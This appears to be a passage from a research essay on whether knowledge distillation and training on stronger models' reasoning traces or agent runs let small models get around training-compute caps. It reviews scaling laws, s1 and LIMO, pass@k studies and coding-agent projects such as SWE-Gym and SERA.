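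If a suitable teacher already exists, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training with the same compute, up to an amount of compute that is higher for larger students. In slides for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Busbridge and colleagues say distillation can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of three. Their paper gives two examples: a 500-million-parameter student reaches a loss of 2.4 with about three quarters of the compute ordinary training needs, and a 10-billion-parameter student reaches 2.2 with about half. The paper attributes these savings to the case that counts all compute spent on the teacher. That contradicts its finding that ordinary training takes less compute in that case, so the figures probably apply to a case where the teacher already exists.

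Distillation's advantage over ordinary training disappears with enough data or compute, because a student's size determines which functions it can compute and distillation doesn't change its size. By the formula for ordinary training, a 198-million-parameter model cannot get below a loss of about 2.38, however much text it is trained on. Distillation has the same lower limit, and the student reaches it only with the best possible teacher. With any other teacher, a student given unlimited text would do worse than it would with ordinary training.

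If the developer also has to train the teacher and counts that compute, ordinary training is the better choice for a single student. Busbridge and colleagues soften this slightly in the conference version of the paper, calling ordinary training "generally preferable". At very large budgets, the two methods give about the same loss. Training a teacher may still be worthwhile if it will teach a whole family of models or also serve customers.

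### What the law implies for a cap

This evidence suggests that the student's capacity limits how much it can learn from a teacher above the cap. A cap on training compute restricts the student's parameters, its training text or both, and even a perfect teacher cannot bring its loss below the floor set by the student's size. A stronger teacher also doesn't always help, so the teacher's compute is a poor measure of what the student gained. In Lu and Liu's experiment, counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student would add 28 times the student's own compute for the 8-billion-parameter teacher trained longest, but only 2.8 times for the same-sized teacher that raised benchmark accuracy more.

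Distilling from an existing teacher still saves training compute, and the student's own total doesn't show the saving. For the invented student, the law predicts a loss of 1.72 after ordinary training and 1.71 after distillation on the same text. The difference is small, but loss falls so slowly at this scale that ordinary training would need about 31 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion to match it. A student recorded at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore perform like one trained ordinarily with 5.5 × 10²⁴. Counting the teacher's inference brings the total to 5.7 × 10²⁴ and cancels the saving. This estimate is rough because the token count is 29 times the largest in the experiments and the difference in loss is smaller than the law's error. A twofold or threefold saving is also well below the factor of ten that Pistillo and Villalobos would allow for.

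If a regulator counted all of the teacher's training compute toward the cap, distillation would not help a developer reach a lower loss under it, because ordinary training with the same total compute does at least as well.

These results concern next-token error, and the Apple experiments did not measure agentic skill. Most of the models scored near chance on a school mathematics test and a general knowledge test, which Busbridge and colleagues attribute to training only on web pages. They did not test students trained on text generated by a teacher model, though they expect their broader findings to hold for such students. Even training the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher on 20 tokens per parameter took less than a thousandth of the compute allowed under a 10²⁵ FLOP cap.

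The result about equal floors may not extend to agentic skill. In the Apple experiments, teacher and student trained on the same web pages, so the student could eventually learn directly from the text whatever the teacher had learned. DeepSeek's traces, however, included solutions that a smaller model had not found through its own reinforcement learning. Recorded agent runs may likewise contain sequences of actions and corrections that are rare in ordinary text, and a student without a teacher could not make up for their absence by training on more web pages.

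## Two models trained on about a thousand reasoning examples

In early 2025 two research groups each fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter chat model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on about a thousand reasoning traces. The resulting models, s1 and LIMO, made much of the gain in competition mathematics that DeepSeek's student of the same size had made with 800,000 samples. Either the traces taught the model something new, or they made it use an ability it already had from pre-training, which researchers call elicitation. The difference matters for a compute cap because an ability from pre-training depends on the student's own compute, while one from the traces depends at least partly on the teacher.

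### How the two groups chose their examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, about half of them from one large set of mathematics problems. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each. After discarding failed requests and badly formatted text, they chose 384 examples from sources they trusted, without testing their difficulty. They then removed every question that Qwen's 7- or 32-billion-parameter chat model could answer, which left 24,496. From these they drew questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces, until they had 1,000 examples in total. They did not require the traces to be correct, and their grader judged only 53.6% of them to be so.

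*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and dropped those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved within four attempts. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and only the 2,125 problems it solved one to three times were kept. R1, the same student and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote the traces. Each solution was scored with a simple formula, in which length counted for 30% and the frequency of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore" made up the rest. The 800 highest-scoring examples became the training set, replacing an earlier version with 817.

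Training s1 took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the training used at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/140,000 of the base model's pre-training compute. LIMO's 15 training passes over 800 examples, each under 16,384 tokens, took less than 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Choosing LIMO's examples probably took more compute than training on them. If the first filter ran on 10 million problems and the mathematics model wrote one 500-token answer to each, that step would have used 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

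### Scores and ablations

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in the s1 paper | – | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in the LIMO paper | – | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| LIMO | 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion student | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

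Budget forcing controls how long a model reasons. When s1 is about to end its reasoning, a program suppresses the end marker and adds the word "Wait". The model then continues and sometimes corrects itself. With this method, s1 solved two more of the 30 AIME problems, and the benefit levelled off after about six repetitions.

The two papers' AIME scores for the starting Qwen model differ by ten points, so a difference of that size between s1 and LIMO means little. The gains over the starting model are much larger. They are also unlikely to come from memorised answers, because LIMO's first version scored 44.6% on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the Qwen model was released. That score comes from the project's own page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025).

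Both groups ran ablations, which repeat an experiment with one ingredient changed. In the s1 experiments, 1,000 examples chosen at random gave 36.7% on AIME, and 1,000 spread evenly over subjects gave 26.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% and took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the extra data brought no substantial gain. But the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −13 to +20 points, so they could easily have missed a useful improvement.

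LIMO's ablations varied the model as well as the data:

| What Ye and colleagues changed | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| 400 examples instead of 800 | 57.5% |
| 2,000 examples instead of 800 | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters | 68.3% |
| Qwen1.5 with 32 billion parameters | 9.2% |

Qwen1.5, in the last row, has the same architecture and size as the Qwen2.5 model behind LIMO and was trained on the same 800 examples, but it scored 54 points lower. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to the better mathematics and code in Qwen2.5's pre-training text.

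### The case for elicitation

LIMO's training set contains at most 13 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 18 trillion used to pre-train its base model. That is too little text to contain much mathematics. Ye and colleagues therefore propose that a few good demonstrations are enough to show a model how to use knowledge it already has from pre-training, provided it also has room to write long answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that s1's pre-training text included large amounts of reasoning and that their fine-tuning "just activates" the ability.

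The incorrect traces in s1's training set fit this view, because a wrong solution can still show how to check a result or try another approach. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) also concludes that distillation from long traces teaches the structure of step-by-step work rather than facts, and that it doesn't require flawless traces or a very wide range of questions.

More direct evidence would come from making a base model reason without retraining it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes such an attempt. The base model writes the text, and a program adds a fixed vector to its internal activations to induce a certain kind of reasoning step whenever a signal from a reasoning model indicates that the step is due. The paper's title gives its conclusion. The base model's parameters stay unchanged, but the researchers fit the vectors to text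 that the reasoning model wrote, so some information still comes from the stronger model.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a limit to this approach. It identified an internal direction associated with backtracking, which means abandoning a line of work and returning to an earlier step. The direction was similar in a base model and in the reasoning model made from it (a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical). Adding it made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. Fine-tuning taught the model to act on a representation that the base model already had.

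That result blurs the boundary between the two readings. A small training set can't transfer much knowledge, but a method may take very little text to convey. A student who knows algebra can learn a new method of proof from a few worked examples, and it would be odd to say that the student could already do such proofs.

### Pass@k and the case for transfer

Single-attempt scores cannot distinguish elicitation from transfer, since both raise them. Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, is more useful. If a model's chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the invented example below, the percentages under A, B and C are the chances of solving each of three problems in one attempt.

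| Model | A | B | C | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 36% | 66% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| After distillation | 60% | 20% | 5% | 28% | 84% | 100% |

After reinforcement learning, the model solves problem A much more often but no longer solves problem B. Its pass@1 is five times the base model's, but its pass@16 is lower. The distilled model can also solve problem C, which the base model never solves. Pure elicitation would raise pass@1 and leave pass@k about the same at large k.

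In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k for several model families on mathematics, code and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better at small k, but their base models overtook them as k grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its reinforcement-trained version at k = 128. In another run, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. The base models were already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced.

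The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored well above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. They conclude that a teacher can supply reasoning patterns the base model lacks, whereas reinforcement learning mostly makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent.

This is the best direct evidence for transfer in mathematics, but it comes from one student trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. It doesn't establish that a thousand would widen the set. Pass@k also doesn't account for the length of each attempt, so a student that writes thousands of tokens per attempt gets more inference compute at the same k. Lucky guesses can also inflate the score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the working by hand on the hardest AIME problems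 the base model solved, and found a valid solution for five of the six clear cases.

No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a model lacks an ability. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 256 attempts will usually all fail, and a student that solves it often will seem to have learned something new. In practice, there may be little difference between an ability that rarely works and one that is missing, particularly for an agent whose failed attempts delete files or send messages.

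### More traces and smaller students

If traces only unlocked an ability the model already had, adding more should soon stop helping. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports on four generations of public training data, all used to fine-tune 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

| Training set | Traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
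| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% | 27.4% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% | 38.8% |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 64.5% |

Quantity doesn't explain all of this. The last step added only a fifth more traces, so its 15-point gain on AIME 2025 probably came more from better-chosen questions and a change of teacher. But Guha and colleagues also found that enlarging a training set by sampling 16 answers to each question improved the students significantly.

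Smaller students seem to need more traces. Bespoke Labs, the company behind the first dataset in the table, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 traces, and it scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, according to the s1 paper. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table scored 14.3%, but a model of that size trained on 1.2 million traces reached 69.0%. Assuming 10,000 tokens per trace, one pass over the 1.2 million traces takes 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/1,500 of the compute used to pre-train the 7-billion-parameter model. A large number of traces can therefore make up for a smaller base model on these tests, with very little additional training compute.

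As in Apple's experiments, a better model was not always a better teacher. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from R1, even though R1 scores higher on their target benchmarks. The s1 group, by contrast, got a better model, s1.1, by replacing Gemini's traces with R1's. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also describes this change.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

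Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer reinforcement learning could overtake the base model at large k. ProRL, a 2025 project, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend the set of solvable problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the same for training with a curriculum (a planned order of problems). The question remains open, and a 2026 survey, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, still describes the base model's limits as largely intact. It attributes this partly to rare rewards and the vast number of possible actions. It also notes that a model learning only from its own attempts seldom finds anything outside its usual repertoire.

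The most relevant reply for agents, Zhai and Shao's *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), reverses both of Yue and colleagues' findings. Zhai and Shao varied k, the number of attempts, and T, the number of times an agent may act and read the result. On tasks that required combining several tool calls, the advantage of reinforcement learning over the base model grew with k. Supervised fine-tuning on matched data shrank the set of tasks the agent could solve. Since the data were matched, they attribute the difference to the agent's own exploration. This result from tool use need not contradict one from mathematics, where a model can write a whole solution without outside feedback. But it is a reason not to assume that behavior cloning widens an agent's abilities because trace distillation widened a mathematics model's.

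Wider coverage doesn't always require a stronger teacher. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which a model helps itself learn from expert solutions. The method reached about the same pass@128 as distillation from Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, with the same number of tokens per example. The gain was more limited on a Llama model weaker in mathematics.

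In some agentic tasks, instructions in the prompt can replace training. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026), a coding agent read a small collection of ordinary trajectories and wrote about a hundred lines of advice. With that advice, models recovered most of the benefit of a reasoning mode on agentic benchmarks while producing 2.7 to 6 times fewer tokens than that mode did. The test covered two models and four kinds of task, and one model got worse at the retail tasks. The models' parameters never changed, so this is evidence that the advice elicited at least some agentic skill the models already had, although it also supplied information about how each kind of task works.

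### What changed after 2023

The earlier paper *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) was much more pessimistic about distillation. It found that open models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style and its way of following instructions, but fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the answers had trouble seeing the difference. The paper recommended improving the base models instead.

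Base models have improved since then, and the gap between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 after identical fine-tuning indicates how much that matters. Students can also learn from long reasoning traces, which became visible with models such as R1 and QwQ. Developers now judge students mainly by whether their answers pass a check, so a convincing style does not help.

The finding about facts has held up better. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), distillation from a teacher that knew recent facts passed those facts on only weakly. A 4-billion-parameter student learning from a mathematics teacher improved from 17.4% to 23.9% on recent problems. That score is for a single attempt, so despite the paper's title, the gain could still come from eliciting skill the student already had.

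### What each reading implies for a cap

If reasoning traces mainly elicit abilities the student already has, the student's own pre-training compute is the right thing to limit. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would rule out the base model of s1 and LIMO, and the 3-billion-parameter model it would allow gained almost nothing usable from LIMO's 800 examples. Compute would still be an imperfect limit, because better pre-training text can give a model of the same size more ability to elicit. A regulator would also have to test base models after fine-tuning. In Ye and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's AIME score rose from 16.5% to 63.3% after a few GPU-hours of training, which is far too little compute to matter under any cap.

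If traces transfer ability, the teacher's compute matters too. OpenThoughts3's 7-billion-parameter student would fit under the same cap, and it outscored LIMO on AIME 2024. Limiting the student's pre-training would not have prevented that, but limiting the training of teachers might have. However, counting all of a teacher's compute toward its student's total would penalise students of R1 and Qwen3-235B for gains that others obtained from a smaller teacher or from expert solutions.

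For mathematics, the evidence supports both explanations: training on traces draws out ability the model already has, and it also transfers new ability. Four hundred examples took the 32-billion-parameter model about three quarters of the way from its own AIME score to that of DeepSeek's student, which is hard to explain unless most of the ability was already present. But the smaller models needed far more traces, and R1's 7-billion-parameter student solved problems that its base model did not solve in hundreds of attempts. Transfer therefore seems to matter most for small students, which are the ones a strict compute cap would still allow.

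### An experiment for agentic tasks

An experimenter could separate the two for agents by giving a model below the cap several hundred tasks with automatic tests, all written after its training data ended. The model would attempt each task 1,000 times, with enough steps to finish. If every attempt at a task fails, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.3%. For 500 tasks, 20,000 tokens per attempt and a 30-billion-parameter model, this would take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the model's pre-training compute.

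The experimenter would then train one copy of the model on successful trajectories from an above-cap teacher and another on the model's own successful trajectories. Both copies would train on the same number of tokens and the same tasks, kept separate from the test tasks, and would then attempt the tasks that the original model never solved. If they did equally well, the teacher's trajectories would have contributed nothing beyond practice in using abilities the model already had. If only the copy trained on the teacher's trajectories succeeded, and it kept its lead as k and T grew, that would be strong evidence of transfer. Repeating the test with teachers trained on different amounts of compute would show whether the teacher's compute affects how many of these tasks the student can solve. If students of a below-cap teacher solved just as many, it would be hard to justify attributing the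 larger teacher's training compute to its students.

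## Coding agents trained on the recorded runs of stronger models

A coding agent has to find the right file in a large program, change it and react to test results, whereas a student model solving mathematics problems only has to write out a solution. Between late 2024 and early 2026, three research projects, SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and SERA, trained open models on the recorded runs of stronger coding agents. On a test of software repair, the best student, with 32 billion parameters, closed about 70% of the gap between its score before this training and its teacher's score. Smaller students scored much lower, and changing a student's tools could undo much of what it had learned.

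### Building tasks and recording runs

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew the tasks in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* from repairs that programmers had already made to public software. Such a repair usually comes with a description of the fault, the code before and after, and tests, which together make a task that a computer can grade. They extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 Python repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history).

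Most of the work was getting old code to run, because each version of a program needs particular versions of other software. Doing this for 11 repositories took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time. The researchers then applied the original programmer's fix to each task and kept the 2,438 tasks in which it made more tests pass.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the tasks with a command line and a file editor. Pan and colleagues kept 491 runs that passed the tests and fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on them. These runs averaged 19 turns and about 19,000 tokens.

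SWE-smith, a 2025 project, creates tasks by breaking working code instead of searching for past bug fixes. A program inserts a bug that makes tests fail, a model writes a bug report, and the teacher tries to fix the bug. This produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, but the method still needs projects with good tests.

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, removed the tests as well. Working at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), they gave the teacher a randomly chosen function and told it that a certain kind of bug was connected with it, although nobody had planted one. The teacher looked around and changed something, often just tidying the code. It then described the change as if a colleague had requested it. In a second run, it saw only the description and tried to make the same change again. A simple formula compares the two results:

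r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

P₁ and P₂ are the sets of lines changed in the first and second runs. If the first run changed ten lines and the second reproduced six of them, r is 0.6. The method works on any repository, including a private one without tests.

Shen and colleagues then tested whether this check helped. They trained students on runs selected at several values of r, from complete agreement to none, and the scores stayed within 2.9 points of one another. The statistical test gave p = 0.066 on few training runs, so it could have missed a modest benefit from checking. Their explanation is that a failed run can still show how to find the relevant code and turn a request into an edit. The inclusion of incorrect traces in s1's training set is consistent with this. A developer who discards nine runs in ten, as in the invented example of the 30-billion-parameter student, may be losing useful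 data.

### Masking what the environment returned

A mask excludes the environment's responses from the training score. These responses can make up most of a trajectory. If an agent writes 50 tokens in one step and the test program returns 450, then without the mask, nine tenths of the score for that step would depend on predicting the test program's output.

Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. In their software library, AgentTune, they give reasoning and answers a weight of 1 and tool calls a weight of 2, because they consider a malformed call more harmful than an imprecise sentence. Their comparison used legal search instead of coding, with Qwen2.5 models as students and a 9-billion-parameter model they had trained to search contracts as the teacher. The percentages are for a single attempt.

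| Student's training | 0.5 billion parameters, contracts | 1.5 billion parameters, human-rights cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4% | 28.3% |
| Answers only | 28.5% | 33.1% |
| Answers with reasoning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Full trajectories, no mask | 41.0% | 49.5% |
| Full trajectories, masked | 45.8% | 55.4% |

Masking added 5 or 6 points, about as much as training on full trajectories instead of reasoned answers. Without the mask, the smaller student returned more correct material but also more wrong material. Lyngkhoi and colleagues describe all their results as internal comparisons, with only one task per student, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to code.

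### Scores on a flawed benchmark

Most published scores for student coding models come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from Python projects. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since September.

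The scores can still be used to compare a student, its base and its teacher, since all three are graded by the same faulty tests. Memorised problems are harder to correct for. If a base model's training data included a repair, fine-tuning may only make the model better at reproducing it, and the gain will look like new skill.

| Project | Teacher | Student | Trajectories | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
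| SWE-Gym | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 491 | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| SWE-Gym | the same | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 491 | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| SWE-Gym | the same | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 491 | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3, 32 billion | 4,776 | 24.4% | 25.3% |
| SERA | GLM-4.6 | Qwen3, 32 billion | 25,224 | 24.4% | 49.5% |

The SWE-smith figures come from a replication by Shen and colleagues. They limited the context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, to 32,000 tokens for the models in the last two rows. GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 60.8% under the same limit, 11 points more than its student.

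The costs are small compared with those of frontier training. Pan and colleagues write that a frontier model usually cost $1 or more per task. Shen and colleagues put a SWE-smith trajectory at $0.52, or about $2,500 for the 4,776 in the table. They spent $2,000 to generate data and train a version of SERA that beat earlier models with fully public data and code. They predict that $9,000 would be enough to match Devstral-Small-2, a strong open coding model with 24 billion parameters. They estimate that SWE-smith would cost 57 times as much as their method for the same performance, but the estimate relies on curves fitted to their own experiments.

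### The teacher's reasoning

SWE-smith's data raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 32.6% but barely improved the newer Qwen3. Shen and colleagues suspect that SWE-smith's developers unintentionally tuned their method to older models. Using the same teacher and the same number of trajectories, Shen and colleagues raised Qwen3 to 30.0% with their own data.

Changing the teacher made a larger difference. GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller relative of GLM-4.6, performs about as well on SWE-bench Verified as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the Qwen3 student scored 41.0% after training on 4,200 of GLM-4.5-Air's runs, 11 points more than after training on 4,776 of Claude's. Shen and colleagues thought that GLM's longer and more elaborate reasoning might partly explain the gap, so they deleted the reasoning from the 4,200 runs and trained on the tool calls alone. The student's score fell to 23.0%, slightly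 below that of the untrained model. This was a single training run, but the drop is too large to be noise.

The teacher's recorded actions were therefore of little use without its reasoning. Companies that sell access to closed models often hide the full reasoning, which on this evidence should make their models worse teachers. As in the OpenThoughts experiments, a teacher's benchmark score was a poor predictor of how much its student would improve.

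Replacing GLM-4.5-Air with GLM-4.6, a stronger teacher, raised the 32-billion-parameter student from 46.6% to 49.5%, but only on large training sets did the advantage appear. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 31.7% with either teacher. It still gained a good deal from having a teacher, since another model built on the same base had reached only 9.4% through reinforcement learning.

### Small agents with search and code

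Software repair is mostly too hard for very small models. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, gave students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters shorter tasks: mathematics problems and factual questions that require several searches. The agents could search a copy of Wikipedia and write Python programs, and they had at most five steps.

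Kang and colleagues recorded runs of the teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems. They dropped the runs with wrong answers and trained the students on the rest, with the tools' output masked. The teacher did worse on hard mathematics as an agent than when it reasoned step by step without tools, which they attributed to its tendency to start calculating at once. They therefore had it write the first step of an ordinary solution and continue from there as an agent. Students trained on these runs scored between 0.7 and 2.4 points higher on average.

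The table shows their average scores over two tests that resemble the training questions and six that differ from them, such as olympiad problems and questions that need three searches.

| Model | Similar tests, before | Similar tests, after | Different tests, before | Different tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.7% | 30.6% | 1.5% | 16.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 15.4% | 45.0% | 5.5% | 23.8% |
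| 3 billion | 34.6% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 29.0% |
| 7 billion | 51.4% | 60.8% | 31.6% | 36.1% |
| 32-billion teacher | 62.8% | – | 40.4% | – |

Comparing the smallest models as agents before and after training makes their gains look larger than they are, because the untrained models often wrote code that would not run and did better without tools. Over all eight tests, the untrained 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 11.0% when it reasoned step by step, against 19.9% as a trained agent. The four students gained between 5 and 9 points over each untrained model's best method.

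Kang and colleagues say that their method does not directly improve a model's core reasoning. The students learned to fetch facts and delegate arithmetic, so they did not have to know or calculate everything themselves. Larger students searched more often, while smaller ones tended to rely on the first document they found, even when it lacked the answer.

### Other tools, other programs and longer runs

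A coding agent works through a scaffold, the software that defines its tools, passes its actions to the computer and returns the results. Shen and colleagues trained SERA with one scaffold, SWE-agent, and found that it performed significantly worse with another, or even with small differences in formatting. It could get stuck, for example by repeatedly checking an edit it had already made correctly. Small formatting differences would hardly stop a person who had learned to repair software. To run SERA inside Anthropic's Claude Code, they had to write a program to translate every tool call and file path into the form used in training, and to match details as small as the spacing of results. They give no score for the model without this translation, so the size of the loss is unknown.

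The students coped better with unfamiliar programs. None of SWE-Gym's training repositories appears in SWE-bench, so its students' gains must come from something more general than knowledge of particular projects. Knowing a particular project also helps. A SERA student trained on 10,000 general trajectories solved 45.6% of the benchmark's problems from Django, a framework for building websites. Another, trained on 8,000 trajectories from Django, solved 52.2%, slightly more than its teacher's 51.2%.

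Shen and colleagues present this as a student matching its teacher by storing knowledge of a codebase in its parameters, though they rate their confidence in the match as low. For each of three repositories, they tried different ways of filtering the trajectories and reported the best result. Without filtering, the students scored below the teacher on all three.

On longer runs, the student fell further behind. Shen and colleagues trained on at most 32,000 tokens per run and then tested with twice that limit:

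| Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SERA student of GLM-4.5-Air | 46.6% | 51.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 50.5% | 57.4% |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 50.0% | 59.1% |

All three models improved when given more tokens, though the student improved least. Devstral-Small-2 reached 68.0% with 256,000 tokens. About a quarter of the teacher's verified runs were too long for the student's training limit, and cutting them short at random damaged the data. Runs that lost only their last few steps did no harm, probably because an agent spends those steps submitting its work. The limit on length therefore comes partly from the training set-up, and training on longer runs might reduce it.

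Pan and colleagues saw another weakness on long tasks. Their untrained 7-billion-parameter model repeated the same action three times in a row in 39.6% of its runs. Training reduced this to 21.0%, but the 32-billion-parameter student still did it in 23.8%. On-policy distillation is meant to help with such mistakes.

Results on a newer benchmark are less favourable. In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 54.5%. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B solved 30 tasks (33.7%) without further training and 32 (36.0%) after fine-tuning on 124 of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs. The fine-tuned model solved three more medium tasks and one fewer hard task. The training runs came from the benchmark's own tasks, which should have made the test easier, yet the gain of two tasks is well within chance.

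The fine-tuned model did read fewer tokens per task, 223,000, down from 595,000. It may have learned the teacher's more efficient way of working without gaining much of its ability to solve harder problems. But the training set was very small, with 124 runs compared with SERA's 25,224, and the base model was already a far better agent than the ones Pan and colleagues had started from.

### Skill in the surrounding software

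An agent's score reflects the whole system. Luo and colleagues divide that system into the model, reusable items such as tools and written instructions, and the harness, their term for the software that runs the agent. A teacher's skill can be transferred to any of these parts, but only transferring it to the model requires training the student.

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, a workflow designed by people improved a 32-billion-parameter model more than training on the teachers' runs did. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 simpler problems, the untrained model solved 3.0% with a scaffold that left all the planning to the model. Training on the teachers' 491 trajectories raised this to 15.3%. The untrained model solved 19.0% with a different scaffold that led it through a fixed sequence of stages.

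Extra attempts can also raise a student's score without making it more skilled. Pan and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a run had succeeded. When their student made 16 attempts at each problem and the verifier chose one, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.6% to 32.0%. The fair figure for the student's own skill is 20.6%, because the other 11 points came from the extra attempts and the verifier. The gain was smaller in Kang and colleagues' experiments, where sampling eight possible actions at each step, discarding code that failed, and choosing by majority added between 0.3 and 2.2 points.

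Some methods do not change the student's parameters. In *AgentDistill* (Qiu, Juan and colleagues, 2025), a strong agent writes small programs as it solves problems, and a language model rewrites and merges them into a general toolbox. Students such as Qwen3-8B receive the toolbox without any training. It improved all three tested students on questions about medical images and on an arithmetic puzzle, to a level comparable with an agent that used GPT-4o and ready-made tools. The toolbox helps only with problems its tools can solve.

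Du and colleagues instead added a fixed vector to Qwen3.6-27B's internal activations before each response. They computed the vector by comparing successful and failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model then solved 35 of the 89 terminal tasks, three more than after fine-tuning. That difference is also small enough to be chance, but the result gives no sign that changing the parameters was necessary.

These methods matter for a compute cap because they add nothing to a student's training compute. A rule that counted a teacher's compute toward the total for any model trained on the teacher's outputs would not cover a toolbox the teacher wrote, even if the toolbox improved the student as much as training would have.

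### How much passed, and from what kind of teacher

There is good evidence that students of about 32 billion parameters gain substantial agentic skill. SERA's student doubled its base model's score on software repair, using its own parameters and one attempt per problem. At 7 or 8 billion parameters, the outcome depends heavily on the task. Kang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student reached 89% of its teacher's score on the tests that differed from its training questions, though it had started at 78%. On software repair, SERA's 8-billion-parameter student reached 63% of GLM-4.5-Air's score. Students below 3 billion parameters learned to use a search tool and write short programs within five steps, but there is no comparable evidence that they can repair software.

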